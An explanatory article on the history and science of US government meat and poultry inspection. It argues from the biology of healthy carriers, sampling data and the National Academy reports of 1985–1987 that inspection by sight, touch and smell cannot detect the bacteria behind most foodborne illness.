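# The scientific case against inspecting meat by sight, touch and smell

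## What did government meat inspectors traditionally do?

Meat inspection is the examination of animals, carcasses and meat products by public officials before the meat goes on sale. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) is responsible for it, and since 1981 has carried it out through its Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). For most of the twentieth century, inspectors judged meat by looking at it, feeling it and smelling it. Examination by the senses is called organoleptic inspection, and the American system based on it is called traditional inspection.

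From the 1970s a growing number of scientists and officials argued that inspectors cannot see, feel or smell the bacteria that cause most illness from meat. The US National Academy of Sciences (the Academy) made the most influential version of this argument in reports published in 1985, 1987 and 1990. In their view, safety has to come from laboratory tests and from how a company runs its own plant, above all through a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). How much of the inspector's old job would remain under this approach depends partly on what the job was and on what Congress had wanted inspectors to find.

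### The laws of 1906 and 1957

Federal inspection began as a service to exporters. In the 1880s, rumours spread abroad that American livestock carried disease. Congress responded in 1890 with a law that let buyers and sellers request inspection of meat before export, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Cattle Inspection* (1990). A second law, in 1891, introduced the examination of livestock for the home market, but uninspected meat could still cross state lines, and some small packing houses had no inspectors.

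In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the Chicago slaughterhouses, and the public was furious. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators to the city for two and a half weeks. Their report, *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Reynolds and Neill, 1906), described meat that workers shovelled off wooden floors they also spat on, and a heap of leathery scraps, pigskin and bits of rope that was to be made into potted ham. In two plants, the investigators watched staff prepare old cans, including a batch more than two years old, for new labels with the government's name. The staff washed off the old labels and warmed the contents.

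Reynolds and Neill thought inspectors examined carcasses carefully and conscientiously after slaughter, though they wanted more inspectors and cleaner instruments. They objected that inspection ended on the killing floor. Inspectors passed the animal as healthy and knew nothing of what happened to the meat afterwards, yet shoppers still read on the can that its contents had been inspected. The only laboratory method Reynolds and Neill came across was examining pork bound for Germany under a microscope for the worm that causes trichinosis. They asked why Americans did not get the same protection.

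Roosevelt asked Congress for power to supervise meat "from the hoof to the can", and the Meat Inspection Act became law on 30 June 1906. Congress re-enacted its provisions the following March, so some accounts date it to 1907. *An Act Making appropriations for the Department of Agriculture* (1907) required government inspectors to examine the carcasses of all cattle, sheep, swine and goats whose meat would enter interstate or foreign commerce. They marked each one "Inspected and passed" or "Inspected and condemned". The law also covered prepared meat products and the cleanliness of plants. An earlier law had required examination of the live animal (ante-mortem inspection). The new Act left this to the Secretary of Agriculture's discretion, as advised by Reynolds and Neill, who thought it had little value in most cases.

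The Act was aimed at disease, filth and fraud. The diseases were those that people could catch from sick animals and that a trained inspector could recognise by sight, such as tuberculosis and cysticercosis, an infestation of the muscle with tapeworm larvae.

Poultry stayed outside the law for another half-century. In 1906 people ate chicken mainly on Sundays. Most households bought the bird alive, or bled and plucked but not gutted, so whoever gutted it in the kitchen could see whether it looked diseased. The National Research Council's *Poultry Inspection* (1987) begins its history with an outbreak of avian influenza in New York in the 1920s. A voluntary federal inspection service began in 1926, and during the Second World War the military bought only from plants that met its sanitary standards. By then a USDA mark helped to sell chicken, and some localities would not admit poultry products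 without one.

Congress passed the Poultry Products Inspection Act in 1957 for an industry that had outgrown its local markets and needed one set of rules. According to the National Research Council, the Act was not a response to any perceived failure of inspection, and its preamble listed the destruction of markets alongside injury to consumers. A health scare therefore played a much smaller part in the poultry law than in the earlier meat law, but Congress still modeled the new Act on the old one and required inspection of every carcass. Amendments in 1967 and 1968 extended both systems to meat and poultry sold within a single state. Until then, the USDA had not inspected 16 percent of the country's chickens.

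Much of the later dispute is about the words "all" and "each" in these statutes. FSIS's *Post-mortem Inspection* (2019), a training manual for its veterinarians, reproduces both passages. The carcass-by-carcass rule comes from the meat law's requirement for a post-mortem examination of the carcasses of "all" cattle and other livestock, and the poultry law's requirement for one of "each" bird. Neither passage mentions sight, touch or smell. Those were the methods of the veterinarians at USDA's Bureau of Animal Industry, who were already examining carcasses in Chicago before the 1906 Act passed.

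### A chicken on the line

Broilers, which are young meat chickens, arrive at the plant in crates. An inspector looks over a sample of the flock, a task that took up less than 1 percent of inspectors' activity in the mid-1980s. Plant workers then kill, scald and pluck each bird, cut through its hocks, open it and draw out the organs, leaving them close to the carcass. The hock cut helps with diagnosis because an infected joint leaks a telltale fluid there, which a wash at that stage would rinse away.

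At the inspection station, the inspector uses the right hand to grasp one of the bird's legs and feel down it for bone disease, then to open the body cavity to see the inner surfaces and turn the bird to see the outside. The inspector uses the left hand to feel the liver's consistency and texture and find any lesions (patches of damaged tissue), then reaches behind the liver and rolls the spleen between thumb and finger while looking at the remaining organs. Rolling the spleen is optional for broilers.

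The inspector has two to three seconds to examine each bird and decide what to do with it. He or she looks for tumours, parasites, bad bruises, inflamed air sacs, signs of blood poisoning, leukosis (a group of cancerous diseases of poultry) and any sign that the bird died of something other than slaughter. Inspectors examined more than 4.7 billion birds in fiscal year 1984.

By then most large plants divided the work among several inspectors. Under a modified system that USDA introduced in 1979, one inspector looked at the outside of every bird, using a mirror to see its back, and two others examined the insides of alternate birds. Lines could run at up to 70 birds a minute, which left under a second for each exterior and about 1.7 seconds for each interior, or roughly two and a half seconds per bird. *Food Safety* (1994), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits government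 programmes for Congress, put the time on the fastest lines at about two seconds a bird. Some inspectors were examining 12,000 birds or more in a day.

### A beef carcass

Inspectors spend longer on cattle and use a knife. In a large plant around 1990, 200 to 400 cattle passed along the line each hour, or one every 9 to 18 seconds. An inspector first watches the live cattle standing and walking. After slaughter, inspectors examine the head, internal organs (viscera) and carcass at separate stations. The plant has to keep each animal's parts matched until the inspection is over, because a finding in the head may condemn the rest of the animal.

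FSIS's *Post-Mortem Livestock Inspection* (2016), the agency's instruction to its staff, sets out the order of work, and it differs little from what GAO staff saw on their plant visits in the early 1990s. At the head station the sequence depends on how the plant presents the head. If the tongue is still in place, the inspector:

- looks over the surfaces and the eyes
- slices into eight lymph nodes and examines the cut faces
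- cuts into the cheek muscles on both sides
- looks at the tongue and feels it.

Lymph nodes filter the fluid that drains from tissues, so an infection such as tuberculosis tends to show up in them as swelling or hard yellowish matter. Tapeworm cysts often lodge in the cheek muscles, which work constantly and have a rich blood supply.

When examining the organs, the inspector looks at the nodes of the gut, the gullet and the spleen, and feels the junction between the first two compartments of the stomach. The inspector cuts into the nodes beside the lungs and feels the curved surfaces of the lungs themselves. The inspector examines the inside of the heart after it is cut from end to end through the wall between its chambers. The liver is handled the most. The inspector slices open its nodes, slits the bile duct in both directions to look for flukes (parasitic flatworms), and feels both sides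 of the organ for hard or discoloured areas.

The inspector examines the carcass last, after it is split with a saw and before it is washed. The inspector feels the kidneys, the diaphragm and the lymph nodes of the groin and pelvis, and looks at the cut muscle and bone, the linings of the chest and belly, the neck and the whole exterior. Smell matters less often, but FSIS gives as examples the odour of urine in an animal whose kidneys have failed, of a burst abscess and of a chemical.

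Almost every cut and squeeze in this routine is meant to detect a cattle disease that leaves a lump, a cyst or a change of colour. The inspector also looks for dung, spilled stomach contents, milk, hair and dirt.

### What an inspector can order

The inspector passes a carcass, retains it or condemns it. If the fault is local, such as a single abscess in a cow, the inspector condemns the affected tissue, the plant cuts it away, and the rest can be sold. If the disease has spread through the body, or if the inspector is unsure, the inspector tags the head, organs and carcass "U.S. Retained", and a government veterinarian decides what to do with them. Only an FSIS employee may remove the tag, and in the meantime the plant may not wash or trim the carcass without permission.

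On a traditional poultry line, a company employee called the trimmer stands with the inspector and does much of the physical work. The trimmer cuts out bruises, drops condemned birds into a can, hangs doubtful ones on a rack for the veterinarian and keeps the tally sheet. Company staff were therefore already at the inspection station before the later disputes over their presence there, which sometimes give the impression that they were new.

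The rules for each condition are specific. A chicken with tuberculosis is condemned whole, while a part slightly reddened by a bruise may pass. When gut contents spill onto a bird, the inspector need not condemn it if the plant promptly reprocesses it under supervision. Under the FSIS manual, the plant must then remove all *visible* specks. Meat that is unsafe, unfit or produced in insanitary conditions is legally "adulterated" and may not be sold. At the slaughter line, inspectors decided largely by sight whether meat was adulterated.

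A plant must make condemned meat unusable as food while an inspector watches. If it doesn't, the Secretary of Agriculture may withdraw its inspectors, a heavy penalty because the plant cannot lawfully ship uninspected meat. Inspectors can also ban the use of a dirty room or machine until the plant has cleaned it.

Inspectors can also stop the line. A poultry station must have a switch for this within the inspector's reach. For cattle, the 2016 instruction requires line inspectors to stop the line if someone is about to get hurt, if plant workers are preventing a complete examination, or if carcasses arrive dirty and the plant has to correct the problem. Only the inspector in charge or the veterinarian has the authority to slow the line, and line inspectors report any worsening trend to them.

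### Slaughter inspection and processing inspection

Once a carcass has passed inspection, its meat may be ground, cured, canned or cooked, often in another plant. Slaughter inspectors examine each carcass, but processing inspectors monitor the production line as a whole rather than examining every product. In the historical section of its 1995 reform proposal, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, FSIS explained that it had made this distinction from the beginning.

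USDA interpreted the legal requirement for "continuous" inspection of processing as a visit at least once per shift. GAO found that a visit to one of the roughly 5,900 processing plants might last fifteen minutes or several hours. Inspectors checked that the plant was clean and the labels were accurate. As recipes grew more complicated after the Second World War, they also checked whether manufacturers had padded products with water, fat or vegetable protein. They still relied mainly on sight, touch and smell.

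Arguments about meat inspection tend to overlook processing plants. For decades, American officials had approved ham and frankfurters based on how a plant operated, without seeing each item. Reformers who wanted inspectors to oversee a slaughterhouse's process therefore had a precedent, but the law on slaughter used the words "all" and "each" to describe what inspectors had to examine.

### The bacteria and HACCP

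Four pathogens, or disease-causing microorganisms, dominate the debate over meat, and thorough cooking kills all of them. *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* live in the intestines of poultry and livestock and usually give people several days of diarrhoea and fever, though either can be fatal. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that crowded cattle feedlots help both to spread. *E. coli* O157:H7, a dangerous strain of a common gut bacterium, comes mainly from cattle and produces a toxin that can destroy a child's kidneys. *Listeria* is mainly a problem in ready-to-eat meats. It survives on equipment, grows in the refrigerator and is most dangerous to old people, to newborn babies and during pregnancy. One plant in the GAO survey found *Listeria* in its product and traced it to a slicer.

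HACCP is a system in which a company identifies the hazards in its own process and controls the steps where it can prevent or reduce them. It dates from the 1960s, when its first use was to keep food for American astronauts safe. Accounts from around 1990 often boil it down to three elements: assess the hazards, find the points of control, monitor them. The standard version has seven principles:

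1. Analyse the hazards, whether biological, chemical or physical, at each stage of production.
2. Identify the critical control points, the steps at which the plant can prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level.
3. Set critical limits for each point. For chilling, the limit might be the one USDA already applied to a four-pound chicken, 40°F (4°C) within four hours.
4. Monitor each point against its limit.
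5. Decide in advance what to do when a limit is missed.
6. Keep records of all this.
7. Verify that the system as a whole is working.

GAO used cattle skinning as its example. The hide arrives unwashed, carrying dung and bacteria that can contaminate the carcass if workers remove the hide badly, so hide removal is a critical control point. The limit might be that the outer side of the hide never touches exposed meat. A quality control employee watches the skinning at regular intervals, such as every hour. If the workers aren't following the procedure, the plant stops the line immediately and corrects the fault. The employee records what happened, and FSIS can review the record later.

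Laboratory tests were too slow for the hourly check, because in 1994 a result took at least 24 hours. They belonged under the seventh principle, where samples taken over time would show whether the whole process was keeping bacteria down. The check at the control point was still visual, but a company employee did it, by watching how the hide came off.

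## Why can the senses not find the bacteria that make people ill?

Traditional inspection works when a disease marks the carcass in a way that a trained person can see or feel, as tuberculosis and tapeworm cysts do.

The bacteria behind most illness from meat usually leave no mark that an inspector can see, feel or smell. *Salmonella*, *Campylobacter* and *E. coli* O157:H7 can live in the intestines of a healthy carrier, an animal that eats, grows and walks normally. In its 1995 reform proposal, FSIS explained that many of the bacteria implicated in foodborne illness cause no obvious disease in the animal, which can still shed them in its faeces. An inspector who opens a carrier finds a normal liver and spleen, but these organs don't show which bacteria are in the gut.

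*Salmonella* sometimes makes the animal ill. FSIS listed salmonellosis, along with cysticercosis, among the diseases that carcass inspection was supposed to keep off the market, and a bird dying of *Salmonella* in its bloodstream looks sick enough to condemn. But *Risk-Assessment Model for Poultry Inspection*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1987 report, explains that inspectors usually condemn a carcass for a visible lesion or condition, such as inflamed air sacs, and not for the particular microbe that caused it. The system was not designed to detect human pathogens unless they produced a lesion that an inspector could observe.

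Inspectors find many sick chickens, but the National Research Council said that most of the microbes that commonly cause disease in poultry do not appear to infect people, though some might.

Carriers are common because the bacteria reach animals by many routes. A chick can pick up *Salmonella* through the hen's ovaries, from a contaminated egg, in the hatchery, or later from feed and water. By the 1980s the industry had tried fumigation and the total confinement of breeding flocks, but contaminated feed was still a widespread problem. Carriage remains high. For a programme that monitors antibiotic resistance, FSIS takes samples from the caecum, a pouch of the gut, of young chickens. In the year to March 2025, it found *Salmonella* in 44.8 percent of these samples and *Campylobacter* in 62.2 percent. In the same programme, 46 percent of samples from market pigs and about 10 percent of those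 from steers contained *Salmonella*.

### From the gut to the meat

The muscle of a healthy living animal is almost free of bacteria. Slaughter brings it into contact with the contents of the gut and with the dirt on the hide or feathers.

A chicken arrives at the plant with faeces on its feathers. The plant scalds it in warm water, which can carry bacteria from one bird to the next, and then sends it through the picker, a machine with rubber fingers that pull off the feathers and are hard to clean. In one study described by the National Research Council, researchers found *Salmonella* on pickers more often than on any other equipment they sampled, both before and after processing started. Most bacterial contamination of the skin happens during plucking, so a bird may already have *Salmonella* on its outside when it reaches the inspector. After plucking, the gut is removed, and if it tears,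 its contents spill onto the carcass. The National Research Council called preventing this kind of soiling the most important part of sanitary slaughter.

In 2022 FSIS staff sampled birds in pairs from the same flock, one after plucking but before gutting, and the other after the plant had treated the carcasses with antimicrobials and chilled them. Boynton, Haro and colleagues (2024), in *FSIS Poultry Exploratory Sampling Program Report*, reported *Salmonella* on 62.6 percent of 4,660 plucked birds and on 5.0 percent of the same number of chilled ones. The first figure is higher than the share of chickens with *Salmonella* in the gut, as one would expect if plucking spreads bacteria from bird to bird. The comparison is loose, though, because the gut samples and the plucked-bird samples come from different years and different tests.

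*Campylobacter* follows the same pattern. An earlier FSIS study, from 2007 and 2008, found it in 71.36 percent of samples before gutting and 10.66 percent after chilling (Food Safety News, *Pathogen Reducing Actions Working for Poultry Industry*, 2009).

Cattle carry the bacteria on their hides, as poultry do on their feathers. FSIS's *Annual Sampling Summary Report Fiscal Year 2024* gives results from 12 beef plants where staff sampled carcasses just after the hide was removed and again after treatment. *Salmonella* was in 28.7 percent of the 606 samples at the first point and 0.33 percent at the second. All 12 plants had waivers from some of the ordinary slaughter rules, so they may not be typical.

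### Too few to see

A *Salmonella* cell is a few thousandths of a millimetre long, and a contaminated chicken may carry few of them. To count them, FSIS staff rinsed each carcass in 400 millilitres of liquid. Boynton and colleagues had counts for 121 of the chilled birds that tested positive. For 102 of these, the rinse held fewer than 10 living cells per millilitre, or fewer than 4,000 cells washed off the whole bird. The median for the other 19 was 27 per millilitre, or about 11,000 cells. These counts are rough. When FSIS tried the method on samples with a known 5 cells per millilitre, the readings averaged 12.3.

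Even bacteria of every kind, taken together, are far too few for anyone to see. A typical plucked bird gave about 25,000 per millilitre, or 10 million altogether. These weigh about a hundredth of a milligram and are spread over the entire carcass.

Bacteria are too small to feel, and smell does not help much either. Bad meat smells mainly because spoilage bacteria have had time to multiply enormously, and the meat on a slaughter line is only minutes old.

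A small number of bacteria can still cause illness. The National Research Council noted that the chance of infection with *Salmonella* or *Campylobacter* tends to rise with the dose, but that a relatively low dose is sometimes enough. FSIS described the dose of *E. coli* O157:H7 needed to cause illness as very low. The bacteria on a carcass also multiply if the meat gets warm. People can become ill even if they cook the meat thoroughly. Raw chicken can contaminate a cutting board and then a salad prepared on it, and FSIS thought that *Salmonella* probably caused more illness this way than through undercooking.

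FSIS estimated that contaminated meat and poultry caused 2.1 million to 5 million illnesses and 1,400 to 4,200 deaths in the United States in 1993. For *Salmonella* alone, the estimate ranged from 348,000 to 2.88 million cases. The range is wide partly because a case of salmonellosis entered the national count only if the patient saw a doctor and the doctor sent a stool sample to a laboratory.

### How many birds carried *Salmonella*, and how many inspectors condemned

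FSIS and its predecessors had been testing raw chicken for *Salmonella* since 1967. The 1995 proposal brought together the results for broilers:

| Survey | Samples | Share with *Salmonella* |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 597 | 28.6% |
| 1979 | 601 | 36.9% |
| 1982–84 | 1,693 | 35.2% |
| 1990–92 | not stated | about 25% |

FSIS estimated that, in the year to March 2025, 3.48 percent of whole chicken carcasses carried *Salmonella* after chilling and 25.41 percent carried *Campylobacter*. These carcasses were ready-to-cook products, so the birds had already passed inspection.

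Condemnations were much rarer than contamination. In fiscal year 1993, inspectors examined 7.09 billion poultry carcasses and condemned 63.9 million, or 0.9 percent. They condemned 384,543 of 129.8 million livestock, or 0.3 percent, counting animals rejected while still alive.

The contrast is striking for chicken and much less so for beef. In a survey that began in 1992, FSIS found *Salmonella* on 1.0 percent of 2,089 steer and heifer carcasses and *Campylobacter* on 4.0 percent of 2,064. The case against sensory inspection of cattle depends more on the biology of carriers than on these percentages, because someone who compared only the totals might suppose that inspectors were catching a fair share of the contaminated carcasses.

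For chicken, too, the two percentages alone do not show which birds the inspectors removed. A small calculation shows how much difference condemnation could have made.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 chickens reach an inspector. In line with the figures above, 250 carry *Salmonella* and the inspector condemns 9. If the inspector condemns carriers at the same rate as other birds, on average a quarter of the nine condemned birds will be carriers.

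| | Condemned | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries *Salmonella* | 2.25 | 247.75 | 250 |
| Does not | 6.75 | 743.25 | 750 |
| Total | 9 | 991 | 1,000 |

About 248 carriers pass and make up 25 percent of the 991 birds that go on to the chiller, the same share as before inspection.

The sensitivity of an examination is the share of contaminated carcasses that it detects. Here it is 2.25 divided by 250, or 0.9 percent. Condemning nine birds at random would, on average, remove the same share of the birds contaminated with *Salmonella*.

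The likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change one's opinion about a bird. For condemnation, it is the rate at which the inspector condemns carriers divided by the rate at which the inspector condemns other birds:

(2.25 ÷ 250) ÷ (6.75 ÷ 750) = 1

Multiplying the ratio by the odds that the bird was a carrier before inspection gives the odds after inspection. The odds before were 250 to 750, or 1 to 3, and multiplying by 1 leaves them unchanged. The ratio for a bird that passes is also 1, so a shopper who learns that a chicken has passed inspection has no more reason than before to think it free of *Salmonella*.

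The assumption of independence is probably not quite true. The National Research Council noted that carcass contamination is more likely in birds with a disease or infection. Birds in one flock also share ancestry and surroundings, so a flock with many condemnations might have more *Salmonella* than most.

If the inspector condemns carriers at twice the rate of other birds, the likelihood ratio for condemnation rises to 2, but only 3.6 of the nine condemned birds are carriers. Sensitivity is then 1.4 percent, and 24.9 percent of the passed birds still carry *Salmonella*. Even if all nine condemned birds are carriers, the maximum possible when nine birds are removed, sensitivity is 3.6 percent and 24.3 percent of the passed birds are carriers.

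The example probably overstates how much condemning birds lowers prevalence, because its 25 percent comes from finished chickens and the share was probably higher at the inspection station. If 626 of the 1,000 birds carried *Salmonella*, as in the 2022 samples of plucked birds, condemning nine carriers would lower prevalence from 62.6 to 62.3 percent. But the example may understate the overall benefit of inspection, because it counts only condemnations. Inspectors also make plants remove visible faeces and clean dirty equipment, which could reduce bacteria without condemning any birds, depending on how reliably visible faeces indicate bacteria.

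### Errors in finding visible disease

USDA data show that between 1969 and 1973, roughly 1 to 1.5 percent of the birds inspectors passed had gross, visible lesions. This error rate varied a great deal between inspectors and from day to day, but little between plants. Inspectors condemned about 5 percent of birds in those years but about 1 percent by the mid-1980s, and the National Research Council doubted that the old error rate still applied. It still concluded that errors could amount to a substantial fraction of condemnations.

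These figures allow a rough estimate of how well inspectors found the birds they were looking for. Out of every 100 birds, they condemned 5 and passed 95, and about 1 to 1.4 of the birds they passed had visible lesions. If all the condemned birds and all the missed ones should have been condemned, inspectors caught around four-fifths of the birds they should have. Some of the missed lesions probably required only trimming, in which case the true figure was higher. Even four-fifths is far above the 0.9 percent in the *Salmonella* example.

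The error rate leaves out bacteria. The Council explained that bacteria and chemical residues on a carcass are rarely visible, so inspectors generally cannot identify the birds that carry them. An inspector who passed a *Salmonella* carrier with healthy organs made no error by this measure. The surveys of 1967 and 1979 suggest that the rate would have been about 30 percent or more if USDA had counted passing a carrier as an error.

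According to a 1978 USDA report, high-speed poultry lines forced inspectors to work well above the speeds at which they would be most effective. Slower lines, better lighting or a second inspector might well reduce the number of missed tumours. They would not reduce the number of missed carriers, because a carrier looks healthy however long an inspector examines it.

### The hamburger outbreak of 1992–93

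On 13 January 1993 a physician in Washington State reported a cluster of children with haemolytic uraemic syndrome, the main cause of acute kidney failure in children. Emergency rooms were also seeing more patients with bloody diarrhoea. Laboratories grew *E. coli* O157:H7 from the patients' samples. On 16 and 17 January, state and federal investigators compared people who had fallen ill with people who had not, and the results pointed strongly to hamburgers from the fast-food chain Jack in the Box.

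By 4 February, 350 people in Washington had fallen ill, and laboratory cultures had confirmed 230 of the cases. Another 12 people had fallen ill in Idaho, 30 in Nevada and 34 in San Diego, where the illnesses had begun in December. Most had eaten the hamburgers, and the rest had caught the infection from someone else. In the end, four people died and more than 500 others became ill.

The restaurants had undercooked the patties. Washington State's standard was 155°F (68°C), and some patties had not reached the 140°F (60°C) that the Food and Drug Administration recommended at the time. Thorough cooking would have killed the bacteria, so the restaurants bear much of the responsibility. But the bacteria were already in the meat when it arrived at the restaurants, and USDA reviewed whether inspection had failed.

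It concluded that inspection had worked as designed. FSIS attributed the outbreak partly to that design, which did not directly require plants to reduce or eliminate pathogens in raw meat.

Biology supports this finding. Cattle can carry *E. coli* O157:H7 without any lesion for an inspector to find. In the survey that began in 1992, FSIS found the bacterium on only 0.2 percent of 2,081 steer and heifer carcasses, and an inspector's routine cutting and feeling would not have identified them. There is still some reason to be wary of the finding, because the department was judging its own inspectors and FSIS published the conclusion in a proposal for new rules that the finding helped to justify.

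Grinding makes a rare contaminant more dangerous because it can spread bacteria from one piece of meat through a large volume of product. If a batch of ground beef contains meat from 100 cattle, each with an independent 0.2 percent chance of contamination, the chance that at least one is contaminated is 1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 18 percent.

FSIS acknowledged in 1995 that consumers could take the words "inspected and passed" as a statement about safety, even though sensory inspection did not address invisible hazards. Some critics thought the wording was misleading and wanted it removed, and FSIS invited public comment on the idea.

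## What did the National Academy reports conclude, and what did they decline to conclude?

In 1983 the head of FSIS asked the Academy to examine the scientific basis of federal meat and poultry inspection. FSIS had spent years testing faster ways to inspect chickens, and according to the National Research Council, FSIS specifically asked about bird-by-bird inspection. Three Academy committees reported on inspection between 1985 and 1990. All three thought inspection did little about bacteria. They were much less certain about what else it achieved, and their advice to FSIS about replacing it differed.

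### 1985: too little data to judge

The first committee wrote the National Research Council's *Meat and poultry inspection* (1985), which covers farms, slaughter, processing and chemical hazards and has a chapter on HACCP. The committee that came after it summarised its findings in the National Academies' *Executive Summary* of the 1987 report. (The National Academies is the umbrella name for the Academy and its sister bodies.)

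The 1985 committee found no comprehensive statement of the criteria that justified FSIS's procedures, no systematic database on contaminants and no complete analysis of how inspection benefited human health. So it could not tell from the existing data whether inspection was protecting the public.

This finding is weaker than a conclusion that inspection had failed. FSIS's *Salmonella* surveys could not settle whether it had, because they covered only inspected birds.

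At the time, FSIS was considering "less-than-continuous" systems, in which inspectors would no longer examine every carcass. The committee discussed recommending one but decided against it, because it lacked the data to endorse either reduced or traditional inspection. It wanted a detailed analysis of the public health risks first, and it advised FSIS to set up a programme to produce such analyses.

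The committee did not ask for a similar analysis before recommending HACCP. In a passage that FSIS later quoted, it urged the agency to apply HACCP "as vigorously as possible" to every step of production, processing and storage. A separate Academy committee, which reported the same year on microbiological criteria for food, also favoured HACCP. It is reasonable to demand more evidence for removing a safeguard than for adding one, because the plant would still have its inspectors if HACCP failed. But almost no one had measured how well either HACCP or inspection prevented illness from raw meat, so HACCP had no better record than inspection.

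### The five-part model of 1987

FSIS responded by commissioning a second study. It asked for a model that could compare the health effects of different inspection strategies, an assessment of the risks from broiler chickens, and a review of the case for sampling. The new committee had essentially the same data as the old one. It concentrated on building the model and did not re-evaluate inspection from scratch.

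The model follows two kinds of hazard, pathogens and chemical residues, through five stages:

1. **Production.** This covers breeding, hatching, feed, and the drugs and pesticides on the farm.
2. **Slaughter.** This runs from the journey to the plant through to chilling, and includes inspection itself.
3. **Packing and further processing.** Knives, saws, cutting boards and hands carry bacteria from one piece of meat to another.
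4. **Distribution and preparation.** Storage temperature, kitchen hygiene and cooking affect how many bacteria reach the eater.
5. **Consumption.** Whether someone falls ill depends on the dose and on the person, with the very young, the very old and people with weak immune systems at most risk.

FSIS had authority over only part of this chain. Its responsibility began at the slaughterhouse, and after the product left the plant, the agency could do little except trace and impound a bad shipment. The Food and Drug Administration was responsible for feed mills but inspected only a quarter to a third of them each year, according to the National Academies' *Application of the Model to the Current FSIS Inspection System*. An inspector on the line might know a local farm by reputation but often had no information about disease in the flock. Growers had good reasons not to volunteer any.

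To compare two strategies, such as inspecting every bird and inspecting a sample, an analyst would first estimate how serious the hazard is, then use the model to list the factors that control it. The analyst would next work out how much each strategy changes those factors, and estimate how much illness would change as a result. The National Research Council said the data were too poor to calculate the change in illness, so that estimate would have to rest on professional judgement.

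A simple equation shows what was missing:

illnesses = servings × *p* × *k* × *r*

Here *p* is the share of servings made from contaminated birds, *k* is the chance that bacteria from such a bird reach the eater through poor cooking or a dirty cutting board, and *r* is the chance that the dose makes the eater ill. The committee had reasonable figures for *p* from the *Salmonella* surveys. It had little data on *k* and *r*, and nobody had measured how much inspection changed *p*.

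### What the committee concluded about inspection

In its central finding, the 1987 committee said the weight of the evidence suggested that inspection could not effectively protect against microbes that cause human disease. It also said there was not enough information to conclude that inspection had no public health benefits.

The two parts are compatible, since inspectors might prevent some illness and still leave most of the bacteria where they were, but people who cite the report often keep only the second. The committee identified a few likely benefits. Each morning an inspector checked that work surfaces were visibly clean, that scalders and chillers were at the right temperature and that no illegal chemicals were on the premises. The committee thought these checks could be useful if inspectors did them properly.

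The committee based its case against inspection mostly on the biology of healthy carriers. It had no trial that compared inspected birds with uninspected ones. The biology is enough to support the claim that inspection cannot find *Salmonella*. The lack of a trial matters more for the claim that a different system would prevent more illness, and the committee said only that the alternatives *may* do better.

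Changes in line speed provided the nearest thing to a test of inspection. The *Salmonella* surveys of 1967, 1979 and 1982–84 covered the same 15 plants, and the lines sped up between the second and third surveys. Inspectors had only 1 to 1.5 seconds for each bird under the newer systems, yet contamination had not risen. This would be expected if inspectors had never removed much *Salmonella*. The evidence is weak, though, because farms and machinery had also changed, and *Salmonella* had risen between the first two surveys without any increase in speed. The committee wanted more studies before anyone concluded that line speed was irrelevant to health.

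Despite the limited data, the 1987 committee told FSIS to "strongly consider immediate changes". This went considerably further than the advice of the 1985 committee, which had wanted a detailed risk analysis before any move away from continuous inspection. The 1987 committee had carried out only a qualitative one. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* warns that qualitative reasoning is often "too vague and prone to error" for definitive decisions about human health. The committee thought such reasoning good enough for initial planning, which is perhaps why it asked FSIS to "lay the groundwork" for a shift away from inspecting each bird rather than stop at once.

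The committee also wrote that if inspection only made chicken look better, there was no justification for the government's intense involvement. This is hard to reconcile with its statement in the same report that deciding which risks are acceptable is a political task outside its remit. Congress had passed the poultry law partly to protect markets, and it could reasonably decide to spend public money on keeping tumours out of chicken even if scientists showed that the tumours harmed nobody.

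### Sampling in place of bird-by-bird inspection

The committee wanted FSIS to keep "substantial resources" in slaughterhouses, especially because farms had so few safeguards, and it did not propose removing inspectors. It described gutting as the riskiest step because the new automatic machines often malfunctioned and tore the intestines. It thought sensory inspection might be one part of a broader quality assurance programme.

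To show what this could look like, the committee sketched a sampling scheme with three stages:

1. A random number generator picks birds from the line, perhaps 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. Inspectors hang them on a rack and examine them by sight, touch and smell in much more detail than the moving line allows.
2. Most of these birds go back on the line. Staff keep a random subsample, between 1 in 20 and 1 in 500, for simple tests at the plant for bacteria and chemical residues.
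3. Some of the subsample goes frozen to a central laboratory for tests that the plant cannot do.

The sampling rates would depend on the records of the plant and the grower. Plant staff could influence how many birds were chosen but not which ones.

A large plant at the time handled 60,000 to 70,000 birds a day. At 65,000 birds a day, the first stage would give inspectors 130 at the higher rate and 13 at the lower. The second stage would leave six or seven birds a day for testing if both rates were at their highest, and about one bird every 38 working days if both were at their lowest.

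These samples are far too small to protect anyone by removing diseased birds. Suppose 1 percent of the plant's chickens have a visible disease. A sample of 130 has a 73 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>), and a sample of 13 has a 12 percent chance. With either sample size, about 650 diseased birds go unsampled, and whether they reach the shops depends on the company's own staff.

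The committee wanted inspectors to examine samples of birds to detect sick flocks, faulty equipment and companies that let their own inspection slip, rather than to catch individual birds. It gave this difference in purpose as its answer to readers who would see a contradiction in keeping a method that it had just said had no demonstrated health value. The committee left open the possibility of dropping the sensory stage in the future for a producer with strong controls and a long clean record, but it did not recommend this under the conditions of the time. It also wanted FSIS to be able to return to examining every bird when a flock gave cause for concern.

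This answer is sound but incomplete. A sample can show that a process is getting worse even when it misses most of the bad items. But sampling works only if someone reacts to the results, and the committee acknowledged that a flock might be fully processed and shipped before any laboratory reported back. In 1987 the second stage would have been a way to learn about *Salmonella*, but it would have had little chance of keeping a contaminated chicken off the market.

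It would also have met a legal obstacle, because the statute required an inspector to examine each bird. The committee said the first stage was partly meant to continue fulfilling FSIS's legal mandate, but did not explain how sampling 1 bird in 500 could satisfy that requirement. It had asked what FSIS should do if legal and historical constraints did not exist. In 1998 *Ensuring Safe Food*, a report by another Academy committee, asked Congress to change the food statutes so that inspection could follow scientific assessments of risk.

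### Chemicals the inspectors could not see

Drug and pesticide residues are as invisible as bacteria, and here FSIS already relied on laboratories. Its National Residue Program tested about 300 chickens a year for residues. The figure comes from a standard calculation. If 1 percent of all chickens contain a chemical, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> = 0.951

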